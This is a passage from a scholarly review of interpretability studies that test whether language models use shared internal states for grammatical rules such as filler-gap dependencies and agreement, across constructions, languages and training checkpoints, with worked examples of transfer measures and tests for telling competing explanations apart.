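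The hubs are also weaker evidence than they might seem. If transfer falls with distance, a language close to all the others will automatically show more transfer in both directions. Which languages are central depends on the sample. Twelve of the fifteen languages are Indo-European and six are Romance, so a central language here is roughly one that resembles the languages of western Europe.

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and skewed toward widely spoken languages, and that sentences from templates differ from natural ones. They also stress that DAS does not reveal the complete mechanism. It can show that a number feature causes the choice of verb in two languages, but not how the model computes that feature or what else the model uses it for. The older English and Spanish study reveals more of the mechanism because it identifies a specific head and a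 specific neuron.

### When the measuring instrument also fades with distance

Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, argues that gradients over typological distance are easy to misread. He studied subject-verb agreement in seventeen languages in a single model, XGLM-1.7B. For each language, he trained a probe on the middle layer's residual stream at the verb to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. He then tested each probe on the other sixteen languages, for a total of 272 ordered pairs.

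The probes transferred less well between more distant languages (correlation −0.66). But a probe's accuracy in its own language also fell with that language's average distance from the others (correlation −0.74). The probe did no better than guessing in Hindi (37.5%), Urdu (43.3%), Turkish (49.3%) and Arabic (49.7%), which are four of the five most distant languages in the sample. A probe that cannot detect errors in Turkish has nothing to transfer from Turkish to English, so part of the drop in transfer with distance may come from the probes' low accuracy in their own languages.

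The obvious remedy is to drop the four languages, which weakens the correlation to −0.47 and halves the variance it explains. This does not show that half the gradient was an artefact, because dropping the most distant languages also narrows the range of distances, which weakens a correlation whatever its cause. Rahbar looked for another four languages whose probes all worked and whose removal would narrow the range equally, but found none. He concludes that he cannot separate the two explanations with his data. To his credit, he also reports the more flattering comparison, in which only two of the 2,380 ways to drop four languages weakened the correlation more.

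He doesn't know why the four probes failed. They had about as many training examples as the others, and the Basque probe reached 75.5% with the fewest. The Hindi result is suspicious because the probe did reliably worse than guessing, which may mean that its labels were reversed or that it was applied to the wrong word. Leaving Hindi out didn't change any of the correlations much.

### Counting languages instead of pairs

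In a second, causal experiment, Rahbar added the direction from one language's probe to the model's activations while the model processed text in another language, and measured how much this strengthened its preference for grammatical sentences. As a baseline, he added random directions of the same size.

Steering with a language's own direction outperformed steering with random directions in sixteen of seventeen languages, by 6.2 on average on a log-probability scale. Directions from other languages outperformed random directions by 2.9 on average, and in 223 of the 272 language pairs.

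The effect also seemed to weaken with distance between languages. The correlation was −0.22, with a p-value of 0.0006 if the 272 pairs are treated as independent. They are not independent, because each language appears in 32 pairs and one unusual language can shift all of them. Rahbar therefore shuffled the names of the languages in the table of distances and recomputed the correlation, repeating this 10,000 times. About 15% of the shuffled tables gave a correlation at least as strong (p = 0.155), so the relationship between distance and the causal effect was no longer significant. The relationship between distance and probe accuracy remained significant under the same test.

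A weak trend is easy to miss with seventeen languages, and Rahbar says only that he found no evidence of one. The steering result therefore doesn't settle whether causal transfer weakens with distance, though he did confirm that the transfer occurs.

The 57-language gradient in shared units that Kryvosheieva and colleagues reported is open to both objections, for the reasons given earlier.

### How far the objections reach the DAS study

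The competence checks described earlier give Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues a good answer to the first objection. Their data contain nothing like Rahbar's four failed languages.

Still, DAS can find only a mediocre direction for a language in which the model is competent. The equivalent of Rahbar's check would be to test whether each language's score on itself falls as the language gets more distant from the others. The researchers have these scores but do not report that comparison.

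The regression also offers some protection here. It has a separate adjustment, called a *random intercept*, for each training language and each test language, which Rahbar's correlations lacked. If directions learned from Farsi are weak and score 2 points lower everywhere, the intercept for Farsi absorbs most of that deficit. The distance coefficient then depends on whether the Farsi directions do relatively better in languages similar to Farsi. A little of the deficit can still affect the distance coefficient, because the regression pulls intercepts toward zero and outlying languages are far from all the others.

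The intercepts address the second objection in a similar way, by allowing for correlation between scores that involve the same language. Ecologists do the same for genetic distances between populations. For instance, *Alternative Quantifications of Landscape Complementation to Model Gene Flow*, a study of longhorn beetles, gives each pair of sites two random effects, one per site.

The protection is incomplete because the regression assumes that distance has the same effect for every language and model. If the effect varies, for example because it is strong in Romance languages and absent elsewhere, ignoring that variation produces too many false positives, as *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes* explains. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues started with a regression that allowed such variation and simplified it until the fit converged, which is standard practice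 but left them with intercepts only. In simulations of this problem reported in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% had an actual rate of 7% with four repeated measurements per condition and 20% with sixteen.

Those simulations concerned interactions, so they bear most directly on the finding that distance matters more in larger models. That result comes from comparing four models, and the regression allows the effect of distance to vary between them only with size. I would give the finding little weight.

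The comparisons with the controls used normalised scores, but the regression used raw ones, which makes the coefficients hard to compare. Filler-gap directions have much higher scores within their own language than other directions do, so the steeper slopes in the last row of the coefficient table may partly reflect higher scores overall.

Rahbar left out pairs of a language with itself, but Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues may have kept them in their regression. They describe a table of scores that includes these pairs, and they do not mention removing them. If the pairs stayed in, they sit at distance zero with the highest scores of all, which could make the coefficient for distance negative on their own. For example, if every direction scored 10 in its own language and exactly 6 in every other, the coefficient would be negative even though scores did not fall with distance between different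 languages. The effect would be greatest where there are few languages and high scores within each one. At the verb in filler-gap sentences, where the coefficient is the largest in the study, 5 of the 25 pairs for each model would be a language paired with itself.

Transfer between languages exceeded the controls whether or not it fades with distance, so the objections do not affect the main result. The gradient is probably real because it appears at all nine positions, but its size is uncertain, and the positions are less independent than they look because they involve mostly the same languages.

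The researchers could easily check this by dropping the pairs of a language with itself, shuffling the language names as Rahbar did, and fitting the same regression to the random-label scores to see whether distant languages respond less to any intervention. Rahbar's random directions had slightly larger effects in unusual languages, which weakly suggests the opposite and would hide a gradient rather than create one.

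Shuffling can't correct for the choice of languages, though. Half of the languages in the number agreement test are Romance, so the distances mostly contrast one family with everything else. The most useful additions would be languages far from the rest that the model still handles well. Basque might be one, since it was the second most distant language in Rahbar's sample and his probe worked on it.

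## Whether learning or losing one case changes the others

The transfer scores between languages come from swapping activations in a trained model whose weights stay fixed. For evidence of a common cause, Evans and Davies instead imagined a speaker who gains, loses or revises one ability, and asked which of her other abilities change with it. Researchers can look for the same patterns in language models by saving a model at many points during training, retraining it on altered text, or changing its weights directly.

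### Questions and topicalization in a small model

Desai and Nair studied a model the size of GPT-2 Small, trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child has encountered by age 12. The text included conversations with children, subtitles from children's television and simplified Wikipedia articles. They applied DAS at 19 points during the first pass through this text, each time comparing main-clause questions ("What did the student read?"), which are common in speech to children, with topicalization ("The book, the student read"), which is almost absent from such speech.

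A direction learned from questions had almost no effect on other questions after 1 million words of training, with an odds score of about 0.8. The score rose to about 3 after 10 million words, passed 8 after about 50 million, and reached 10.56 at 100 million. Transfer between the two constructions rose over the same period, but it averaged 1.33 points lower than the scores within each construction across all checkpoints. The gap was about 3 points at 100 million words, so the constructions did not converge during this pass.

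Transfer was stronger from topicalization to questions than the reverse, by 0.57 points on average, although Desai and Nair had predicted that it would run from frequent questions to rare topicalization. They suggest that the model develops a specialised representation for questions because they are so common in its training data, and uses a more general one for topicalization. Another possibility is that the asymmetry comes from DAS. A direction learned from questions can partly encode the presence of a question word, which is useless for topicalization. This problem can't arise when the direction is learned from topicalization, because those sentences have no question word.

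It is also unclear whether the asymmetry lasts. The model was trained on ten passes through its text, and Desai and Nair tested later checkpoints too. They write in their appendix that the two directions of transfer became similar after the first pass, but in a plot caption there, they write that the asymmetry persisted and slightly increased.

Animacy mattered here, as it did in the larger Pythia models. Scores were 0.67 higher when the fillers in the training and test sentences both denoted people or both denoted things. That is about half the advantage of training and testing on the same construction.

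Desai and Nair conclude that the model learns a shared representation, but that it needs far more text than a child does. Children are sensitive to filler-gap dependencies by 18 months and have robust knowledge of them between ages 3 and 5. The 10-million-word checkpoint corresponds to ages 2 to 5, and the effects at that checkpoint were weak. Desai and Nair take this as a reason to think that human learners also rely on biases specific to language.

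The comparison with children is loose because experiments with children measure behaviour, while an odds score measures how strongly one intervention changes a prediction. The thresholds for "moderate" and "strong" effects also come from Pythia models that trained on much more text. It would be fairer to compare the model's choices between endings at each checkpoint with children's choices. The output words are also a problem. The gap is followed by a question mark in one construction and a full stop in the other, so a direction that favoured any mark ending a sentence would transfer between them. Desai and Nair acknowledge that punctuation may be a confound.

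### Why a rare construction might lag

Kumon and Yanaka followed filler-gap constructions through the training of Pythia 1B, using checkpoints at steps 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 10,000 and the final step, 143,000. When they patched the residual stream, scores for embedded questions were close to their final values by step 4,000, about 3% of the way through training. Scores for pseudo-clefts ("Who the man liked was"), which are much rarer, were still below theirs at step 10,000. Early layers improved faster than later ones in both constructions, and the model ended up using the same mechanism for both.

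The model could have learned a single mechanism despite the delay. It might already have a general state for fillers while it is still learning that "Who the man liked" can be the subject of a sentence and that "was" should follow, just as Evans's speaker can have the state for *F* before she learns *b*. Once the model learned these things, it could use the same state for pseudo-clefts.

Two results at step 4,000 would support this explanation. First, the three attention heads that matter for every construction in the finished model would already matter for pseudo-clefts, even if only weakly. Second, inserting the filler signal from an embedded question into "That the man liked", the pseudo-cleft's counterpart without a filler, would make the model predict a gap, even if pseudo-clefts don't yet reliably produce that signal. Kumon and Yanaka did not try such an insertion.

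Replacing the entire residual stream at the last word, after the final layer, reproduces the source sentence's prediction, so a low score there means only that the model does not yet distinguish the two sentences sharply. Scores for individual attention heads are better evidence of the route the information takes, and they rose faster than the residual-stream scores in both constructions. The heads may therefore have been carrying the filler's signal before the later layers made full use of it.

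Rozner and Shain found that early transfer can also be superficial. When they applied their one-sentence retraining method to 13 checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B, they saw almost no transfer in the untrained model. By step 512, a wrong ending learned in one construction spread to others, but it spread about equally to matched sentences without a filler. The transfer mostly depended on the output words. For instance, relative clauses and pseudo-clefts, which both mark the gap with "was", strongly affected each other. The model began to separate sentences with and without fillers around step 1,000, and the difference was clear by step 2,000. Desai and Nair's rising curves might include a similar early stage, because DAS cannot use the sentences without fillers as a separate comparison.

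### Adding and removing training sentences

Saved checkpoints show the order in which abilities appear, but not whether learning one construction helped the model learn another. To test that, a researcher has to change the training data.

Howitt and colleagues tried this with an LSTM in 2024. They added 864 sentences to a corpus of about 3 million and retrained the network. In one experiment, the new sentences were clefts like "It is these snacks that Mary bought", mixed with similar sentences that had no gap. In the other, they were topicalized sentences and their counterparts. The table shows how strongly each network linked fillers to gaps. More negative numbers mean a stronger link, and positive numbers mean the network had not learned the dependency.

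| Construction | Original network | After extra clefts | After extra topicalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | −0.91 | −0.95 | −1.13 |
| Cleft | −0.95 | −1.02 | −0.61 |
| "These snacks are tough to buy" | −1.89 | −1.88 | −1.87 |
| Topicalization with an introductory phrase | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Howitt and colleagues concluded that the network learned each construction separately. The results are consistent with that, but the test was weak because neither experiment clearly taught the network the dependency whose spread the researchers wanted to measure. The original network already linked fillers to gaps in clefts, so training on more clefts could add little. Training on extra topicalized sentences taught only part of the dependency. A gap became less surprising to the network after a filler, but an ordinary object there did not become more surprising.

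The results for islands were more informative, because the extra clefts had an effect. The network got better at recognising that a filler can't belong to a gap inside a relative clause, both in clefts and in embedded questions, but worse at this in sentences with "tough". The improvement in embedded questions could reflect shared learning, although that test set was small. The decline on "tough" sentences suggests that the network was relying on superficial similarities.

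*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes several studies in which researchers removed constructions from the training text. Misra and Mahowald (2024) deleted phrases like "a beautiful five days" and found that transformers still learned to handle them from related phrases that remained. Their models resemble Evans's learner, who understands 81 sentences that nobody taught her. Patil and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion for a range of grammatical phenomena.

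In Oba and colleagues (2024), models learned that an invented word goes with "herself" from direct examples, such as the new word followed by "loves herself". They did not learn this from sentences in which more words separated the two, such as the new word followed by "helping the child loves herself". Sindlinger and colleagues ask whether models in the deletion studies generalised, or whether leftover word combinations kept their accuracy modestly above chance. Oba and colleagues' negative result is ambiguous too. The models may have no common state for the two kinds of sentence, or they may have failed to work out what "herself" referred to in the harder kind.

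Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, ran the most systematic experiment of this kind. They trained five transformers of about 67 million parameters on Wikipedia text and studied 15 phenomena from BLiMP. For each phenomenon, they used *influence functions*, which estimate how much each training sentence contributed to the model's preference for the grammatical option. They set aside the sentences that contained the phenomenon, deleted the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained the model from the same starting point.

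Deleting the sentences that supported a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 percentage points. For all 15 phenomena, in all five models, this drop was larger than the drop from deleting random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Accuracy on other phenomena in the same BLiMP category fell by 2.2 points on average, and accuracy on phenomena in other categories fell by 0.4 points.

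So related phenomena depend to some extent on the same training sentences. We would expect this if the phenomena shared a common state, but the result could also be explained by which sentences were deleted. Sentences that help a model with agreement across a relative clause probably include many with agreement across a prepositional phrase. Dai and colleagues' filter would keep those sentences on the list for deletion, because they are not direct examples of the relative-clause case. Deleting them would remove direct examples of agreement across a prepositional phrase, so accuracy on that phenomenon would fall even if the model had a separate state for each. A better test of a common cause would delete only sentences that are not direct examples of either phenomenon.

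The choice of sentences also depends on the influence estimates. Sindlinger and colleagues checked such estimates by training models with and without sentences that had a known property. Sentences with high estimates were relevant on average but did not always have the property, and the results varied with the phenomenon, model size and estimation method. Dai and colleagues found that deleting the chosen sentences and retraining did lower accuracy, which is a good answer to the general worry about such estimates.

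### Correcting one case and checking the rest

Rozner and Shain's one-sentence retraining is the closest match to Davies's test of revision. Besides filler-gap sentences, they tried it on the ending "-er", where the right answer is less controversial. The ending forms comparatives like "taller" and nouns like "teacher", which look alike but follow different rules. They trained RoBERTa-large, a model that fills in blanks, on a single sentence to prefer "tall" where "taller" belonged, or "teach" where "teacher" belonged. The average effect was 1.73 in log-odds on other words of the same type and 0.003 on words of the other type. In an untrained version of the model, the change spread only between words that shared a piece of text. The method can therefore distinguish words that share a rule from words that share only an ending.

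The filler-gap training did little damage to unrelated abilities. Pythia's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 23.58 to 23.60 on a sample of 10,000 words. The effects of the training also spread much less to Boguraev and colleagues' two controls than to other filler-gap sentences.

This is good evidence that the filler-gap constructions share something in the weights. To locate the shared part, Rozner and Shain propose limiting the updates to particular layers or modules. Heads like the three that Kumon and Yanaka found would be a natural first choice. If updating only those heads still spread the correction to other constructions, and updating only other heads in the same layers did not, those heads would be a strong candidate for the common cause.

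### Damaging one case and measuring another

A full test of loss would find a state and then damage it. Suppose a researcher uses only questions to find the units that matter for questions, sets those units to zero, and measures accuracy on questions, clefts and an unrelated ability, such as agreement. She repeats this with units found from clefts, and with random units. The accuracies below are invented.

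| Units set to zero | Questions | Clefts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Found from questions | 60% | 70% | 93% |
| Found from clefts | 72% | 60% | 94% |
| Random | 88% | 88% | 93% |

Damaging the question units lowers the score on clefts by 20 points, and random damage of the same size lowers it by 2. Damaging the cleft units lowers it by 30. After subtracting the 2 points for random damage from each, damaging the question units has 18/28, or 64%, of the effect on clefts that damaging the cleft units has. Damaging the question units lowers agreement no more than random damage does. If it had lowered clefts only to 88%, questions and clefts would seem to rely on different units.

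No published study seems to have run this whole test on a grammatical rule. Kryvosheieva and colleagues damaged each phenomenon's units but measured the effect only on that phenomenon. Kumon and Yanaka came closer. When they weakened the three heads to 0.8 of their normal strength, accuracy fell on most of the filler-gap tests where it had room to change. But they had chosen heads that mattered in all seven constructions, so the experiment could not show whether weakening heads chosen from one construction would also lower accuracy on the others.

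Tang's experiment on "any" is a better example of loss spreading from one set of cases to another, because removing a direction derived from some licensing contexts also weakened licensing in others.

Two other studies damaged neurons that were not chosen using a single construction. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), researchers suppressed the negative inputs to 1% of the neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, taken from a special class. Errors rose sharply on subject-verb agreement and ellipsis, which follow different rules, but less on determiner-noun agreement, even though it is also a kind of agreement. The effect was largest in the early layers. These layers may do work that many rules need, in which case damaging them is like the failed nutrient supply in Davies's example.

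*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) removed syntactic neurons that a model used both with and without priming from another language. The overlap was between two conditions of use, so the result is weak evidence on whether two rules have one cause. The study also makes a prediction that would test loss across languages. Removing certain attention neurons should harm a model whose first language is grammatically similar to its second, because the neurons carry useful knowledge from one to the other. If the first language is very different, removing them should reduce interference.

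The choice of unrelated abilities matters in all these tests. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* concluded that information about grammatical errors isn't cleanly separable from a model's general representation of a sentence. If that is right, damage to almost any grammatical state will do some harm elsewhere, so researchers should compare effect sizes instead of expecting no effect on unrelated abilities.

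Even a clean result would not show what the damaged state contained. In Riemenschneider and Frank's artificial languages, removing the subspace found in one language destroyed arithmetic in the other, even though the model stored different answers there for each language. Editing the state would be more informative. A researcher could change the weights the model uses for questions so that it predicts "him" after "I know who the man liked". If it then also predicted an object after "It was the boy that the man liked", but still predicted "are" after "The keys to the cabinets", the change would have spread in the way Davies described.

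## What partial transfer implies

Suppose a researcher learns a direction from embedded questions. It has an odds score of 5 on new questions and 2 on clefts, and the controls score close to zero, so transfer is 40%. These numbers are invented, but most of the results so far look something like this. Even if every control is in place, at least four arrangements inside the model could explain the figure:

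- A shared part: in every cleft, the state that questions use accounts for 40% of the effect, and something else accounts for the rest.
- A mixture: four clefts in ten use the question state, and the other six don't use it at all.
- Neighbouring directions: clefts have a direction of their own, which lies close to the one for questions.
- Unequal access: both constructions use one state, but clefts write a weaker signal to it, or later layers respond to it less in clefts.

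Only unequal access leaves a single state behind all the outputs, as Evans required.

A shared part would be unsurprising in a language model. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that these models form internal structures comparable to a kind of human understanding, but that "parallel mechanisms" make them radically different from people. They describe *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to generalise while its internal complexity falls. A shared part might therefore be a stage in training, in which a general state gradually replaces the specific ones. Desai and Nair's small model showed no sign of this during its first pass through the data.

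The best parallel for a mixture comes from arithmetic. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers between 1 and 10. They tested whether each layer held the separate numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total. For each possibility, they used DAS to find a 256-dimensional subspace and counted how often swapping its contents produced the predicted answer. Through layer 4, the model held the numbers separately, and by layer 11 it held only the total. In between, the descriptions based on a sum of two numbers all had intermediate accuracy. The sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other two sums, probably because the model processes text from left to right.

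Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the layers in between hold different quantities for different inputs. They therefore combined several simple descriptions, assigning each input to one description or none. Such a combination becomes less accurate as it covers more inputs.

Intermediate accuracy does not prove a mixture, though. If every swap moved the signal only part of the way, that might still produce the predicted answer for some pairs of inputs but not others. Sorting inputs can also become circular, because a researcher who picks out the high-scoring clefts and reports excellent transfer among them has only restated the scores. She needs to use something other than the scores, such as whether the filler is a person or a thing, to predict which new clefts will score highly.

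### Two directions that lie close together

The *cosine* of two directions measures how closely they align. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular, and for vectors of length 1 it equals their dot product. Suppose the question direction *a* and the cleft direction *v* have a cosine of 0.6, and a pair of clefts differs only along *v*, by an amount *k*.

A swap along *a* first measures the difference between the two clefts along *a*, which is 0.6*k*, and then adds 0.6*k* times *a* to the base activation. This moves the cleft signal along *v* by 0.6 × 0.6*k* = 0.36*k*. The cosine is applied twice, once in measuring the difference and once in changing the activation.

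In a two-dimensional example, let *v* = (1, 0) and *a* = (0.6, 0.8), and let the base and source activations be (1, 2) and (6, 2).

- The position of the source along *a* is 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.2.
- The position of the base along *a* is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2.
- The difference is 3, so the swap adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4).
- The new activation is (2.8, 4.4).

The first coordinate carries the cleft signal. A full swap would have raised it by 5, from 1 to 6, but this swap raised it by 1.8, or 36% of that. It also raised the second coordinate by 2.4, although that coordinate had the same value in both clefts. If later layers use the second coordinate for something else, the output could change for a reason unrelated to the filler.

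If the log-odds of the two endings change in proportion to the signal, transfer will be 36%, and a transfer of 40% would require a cosine of about 0.63. If later layers respond only when the signal passes some threshold, the same change in the signal could have no effect or nearly the full effect.

A cosine of 0.6 is much higher than unrelated directions usually have. Random directions in a space with *n* coordinates typically have a cosine of about ±1/√*n*. For the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 Small's residual stream, that is about ±0.036, and a swap along a direction with that cosine would move the signal by about 0.1%. So the question and cleft directions almost certainly have something in common, but they are not the same.

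Random directions are a lenient baseline, however. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, which could make two learned directions more similar than two random ones. Both learned directions might also make the same full stop more likely. A better baseline is the cosine between the question direction and a direction for an unrelated phenomenon. The researcher should also learn the question direction twice, from different sentences. If those two directions have a cosine of only 0.7, then a cosine of 0.6 between questions and clefts is close to the highest the method can give.

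In the same geometry, a shared part is hard to tell from neighbouring directions. The cleft direction equals 0.6 times *a* plus 0.8 times a perpendicular direction *w*, which is (0.8, −0.6) in the example. Swapping along *a* gives 36% of the effect, and swapping along *w* gives the other 64%. This could be described as one cleft direction near the question direction, or as a shared direction plus a cleft-specific one. Both descriptions predict the same result for every swap at that place in the model, so choosing between them requires finding out which components write the signal.

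### Tests that separate the explanations

The easiest check is to learn a direction from clefts and score it on new clefts. If it also scores about 2, the question direction works as well on clefts as one learned from them. Transfer is then 100% of what is possible in clefts, which points to unequal access.

Value insertion can show whether two constructions differ in the strength of a signal or in how strongly later layers respond to it. An intervention's effect is roughly the size of the change in the signal multiplied by the strength of that response. Suppose that in questions the change is 5 and the response is 1. An effect of 2 in clefts could come from a weaker signal (2 × 1) or a weaker response (5 × 0.4). Inserting the signal from a question into a cleft would give an effect of 5 in the first case and 2 in the second.

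Scores for individual sentences can reveal a mixture, in which about four clefts in ten would score near 5 and the rest near 0. The other explanations predict scores clustered around 2. Because single scores are noisy, the researcher should test each cleft with several source sentences. Some verbs also make a gap easier to predict than others, so she should compare each score with the effect of swapping the whole activation in the same sentence.

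She can also swap the question direction and the cleft-specific remainder, separately and then together. With a shared part or neighbouring directions, a typical cleft would score about 2 for the question direction, 3 for the remainder and 5 for both. A mixture would give the same averages, but in any one cleft a single swap would produce the whole effect. With unequal access, swapping the remainder would add nothing. The separate scores may also not sum to the joint score. If each swap alone gives almost the full effect, the two parts are backups for each other. If neither has much effect alone but the joint swap does, both parts are needed.

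The last step is to patch the attention heads that write the question direction while the model processes clefts.

| Explanation | Scores of individual clefts | Score of a cleft-trained direction on clefts | What the question heads do in clefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared part | Mostly near 2 | About 5 | Write part of the signal |
| A mixture | Near 5 or near 0 | About 3 | Write the signal in some clefts only |
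| Neighbouring directions | Mostly near 2 | About 5 | Write none of it |
| Unequal access | Mostly near 2 | About 2 | Write all of it |

The figure of 3 for a mixture assumes that the other six in ten clefts all use the same perpendicular direction. In that case, a single learned direction works best when it fits the larger group.

Kumon and Yanaka found the same three heads in all seven constructions, which fits the idea that the constructions share part of their representation better than the idea that they use neighbouring directions. However, patching whole heads can't show that the heads write the same signal each time. The components that read these directions also matter, because a neuron whose input weights point halfway between two directions would respond equally to both.

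### Sources, sinks and the argument from asymmetry

If the same state underlies questions and clefts, interventions should transfer equally well in both directions. Boguraev and colleagues found sources and sinks among English constructions, and this asymmetry counts against a single filler-gap state unless something else produces it.

Neighbouring directions don't make transfer asymmetric. The cosine of *a* with *v* equals the cosine of *v* with *a*, so the signal moves by 36% either way. But equal transfer can look unequal if the denominators differ. If the full effect is 10 in questions and 5 in clefts, the same transferred effect is twice as large a percentage in clefts as in questions.

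| Transfer | Raw score | Divided by the training construction's score | Divided by the test construction's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to clefts | 1.8 | 18% | 36% |
| Clefts to questions | 3.6 | 72% | 36% |

Boguraev and colleagues divided by the training construction's score. On that measure, constructions with low scores of their own tend to look like sources, and those with high scores like sinks. Even if both constructions in the example used a single state, with identical directions, transfer would be 50% from questions to clefts and 200% from clefts to questions. The rare constructions tended to be sinks, so it would help to check whether they also had high scores of their own.

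Training data could also cause partial transfer. A model may handle a rare construction less reliably, and DAS may then learn a poorer direction from it. Rahbar's warning about weak probes applies to constructions as well as languages. Even if the model had one state for both clefts and questions, a poor direction learned from clefts would do badly on questions, while a good direction learned from questions would do well on clefts. The researcher could recognise this case because the question direction would beat the cleft direction on clefts.

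Boguraev and colleagues' explanation, that rare constructions reuse the mechanisms of similar frequent ones, doesn't predict an asymmetry if taken literally. If clefts used only the question mechanism, a direction learned from clefts would capture that mechanism and work on questions too. To account for the asymmetry, questions must also use something that clefts don't.

Suppose clefts use only a shared direction, while questions get 40% of the effect from that direction and the rest from a second one, perhaps tied to question words. Swapping both question directions would have the full effect in clefts, but swapping the cleft direction would have only 40% of the full effect in questions. Learning a single direction from questions would hide this asymmetry, because that direction would blend the two and transfer would be 40% both ways. Studies that learn one direction per construction therefore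 can't detect that one state is part of another, but learning subspaces of two or more directions might.

If clefts do use part of what questions use, the two constructions have different states overall but share one. The shared state could still underlie the filler-gap rule, and the extra direction could be specific to questions. So even a real asymmetry would not rule out a common cause.

The argument is weaker between languages, where Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues found hubs instead of separate sources and sinks. But they also found that transfer declines gradually with typological distance, which makes it hard to say at what point two languages stop sharing a state.

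### Strict and graded versions of Evans's condition

Neighbouring directions and a mixture both fail a strict reading of Evans's condition. Evans's view also rules out defending the mixture by saying that the model has the rule but doesn't always apply it, like a person who knows a spelling rule and sometimes forgets to use it. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* quotes a passage in which he denied that a speaker can keep tacit knowledge of a rule but perform wrongly through "not thinking" of it at the right moment. That excuse makes sense for beliefs, which a person can have without always applying them.

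A shared part is a harder case. In Evans's example language, two states explain the speaker's reaction to *Fa*, one for the name and one for the predicate, so a second state is not itself a failure. But those states do different jobs and the speaker needs both, whereas the two states in a cleft with a shared part do the same job. Suppose the model makes the right ending 20 times as likely as the wrong one in clefts, a log-odds of about 3. If the shared state accounts for 40% of that log-odds, removing it leaves 1.8, and the right ending is still 6 times as likely. The model would choose correctly in most clefts even without the state that was supposed to explain its choices, so on the strict reading the condition fails here too.

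A model that fails the condition for one rule might still meet it for a narrower rule, such as one for fillers that denote people. This is a fair conclusion if the researcher chose the narrower rule in advance. But if she keeps narrowing the rule until the test succeeds, she will end up with something like Evans's list theory, and any system that memorises sentences will pass.

Alternatively, the condition can hold to a degree. Davies's *causal systematicity* requires a common causal explanation for a group of input–output pairs that follow one pattern, and we can ask how much of that explanation is common. Pîslar and colleagues describe a similar step in the theory behind interchange interventions. Strictly, a simple model describes a network only if every intervention on the network has a matching effect in the simple model, but in practice researchers report the proportion of interventions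 that match.

There is a good argument for the graded reading. A strict condition groups a model in which 90% of the effect is common to all constructions with one that has memorised every sentence, and we care about the difference between them. Probably no large trained network would pass the strict test for any interesting rule, either.

The graded reading also has problems. The degree of transfer depends on which sentences and swaps the researcher samples, and on the scale, since the same pair of scores gave 37% transfer on a logarithmic scale and 5% on another. A transfer of 40% doesn't mean that there is a 40% chance of a common cause, or that the model knows 40% of the rule. Calling a model "partly systematic" adds something to the transfer score only if the degree predicts results beyond the swaps that produced it. For example, if transfer is 40%, correcting the model on questions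 by editing its weights should change its behavior on clefts about 40% as much.

An older debate about neural networks suggests what else to look for. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) contrasts two accounts of how a grammar relates to a network that only roughly follows it. On Paul Smolensky's "Newtonian" account, the grammar describes an idealised subset of the network's behaviour, but explicit or tacit knowledge of the grammar doesn't cause that behaviour. On the "rogue" account, one of two systems, or one of two aspects of a single system, embodies the grammar.

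Partial transfer is compatible with both the rogue and Newtonian accounts. If the rogue account is right, we should be able to isolate a part that makes the same contribution in every construction, with the differences in a remainder. If the Newtonian account is right, there may be no such part, only directions that resemble each other to varying degrees. Intervening on the shared direction and the remainder separately, and tracing which parts of the model write each, would therefore also provide evidence about which account is right.

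### Overlapping generalizations instead of rules

Some linguists would not expect a single state in the first place. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, argue that people produce and understand sentences by combining a vast network of constructions. In their sense, a construction is any learned pairing of a form with a range of functions, from single words to abstract sentence patterns. They contrast constructions with rules as follows:

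| Constructions | Rules |
|---|---|
| Sensitive to similarity and frequency | Insensitive to both |
| Dependent on context | Independent of context |
| Related to one another in a complex network | Listed without structure |
| Restrict their open slots in many ways | Restrict variables only by grammatical category |

One example is "ago", which normally follows a period of time. People also understand "three rest stops ago", because the construction makes them interpret rest stops as a measure of time. Another is "X is the new Y", where "Semiconductor chips are the new oil" makes sense but "Orange is the new oil" doesn't, although both fill the slots with the same grammatical categories. Weissweiler and colleagues do allow for constructions that behave like rules, as a limiting case.

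This view predicts partial transfer. If constructions form a network, clefts and questions should overlap only in part, more similar constructions should overlap more, and frequency should matter. Boguraev and colleagues found roughly this pattern in English. The view also helps explain why transfer drops when the filler changes from a person to a thing, which no filler-gap rule predicts. Weissweiler and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Ewa Dąbrowska, which found that the particular words in sentences with long-distance dependencies affected laypeople's judgements more than linguists'.

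Partial transfer supports the view only weakly, because the view allows rule-like constructions and so would also have been compatible with complete transfer. Its testable prediction is that transfer follows frequency and similarity, and the evidence for this is mixed. Frequent constructions had only a weak tendency to be sources, and Boguraev and colleagues explained the exceptions after seeing them. A single state could also produce frequency effects if training strengthens the response to that state more in common constructions.

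The contrast with rules is also overstated for some grammars. Sag states the general pattern of his grammar as a rule, but the grammar is also a structured network, because his five filler-gap constructions are subtypes of that pattern. Evans's condition could apply both to the general pattern and to each construction's peculiarities. Finding one shared state and another specific to each construction would then support this kind of grammar, provided that the shared state accounts for the gap itself and the specific state accounts for something else, such as word order. A problem arises if both states predict the gap.

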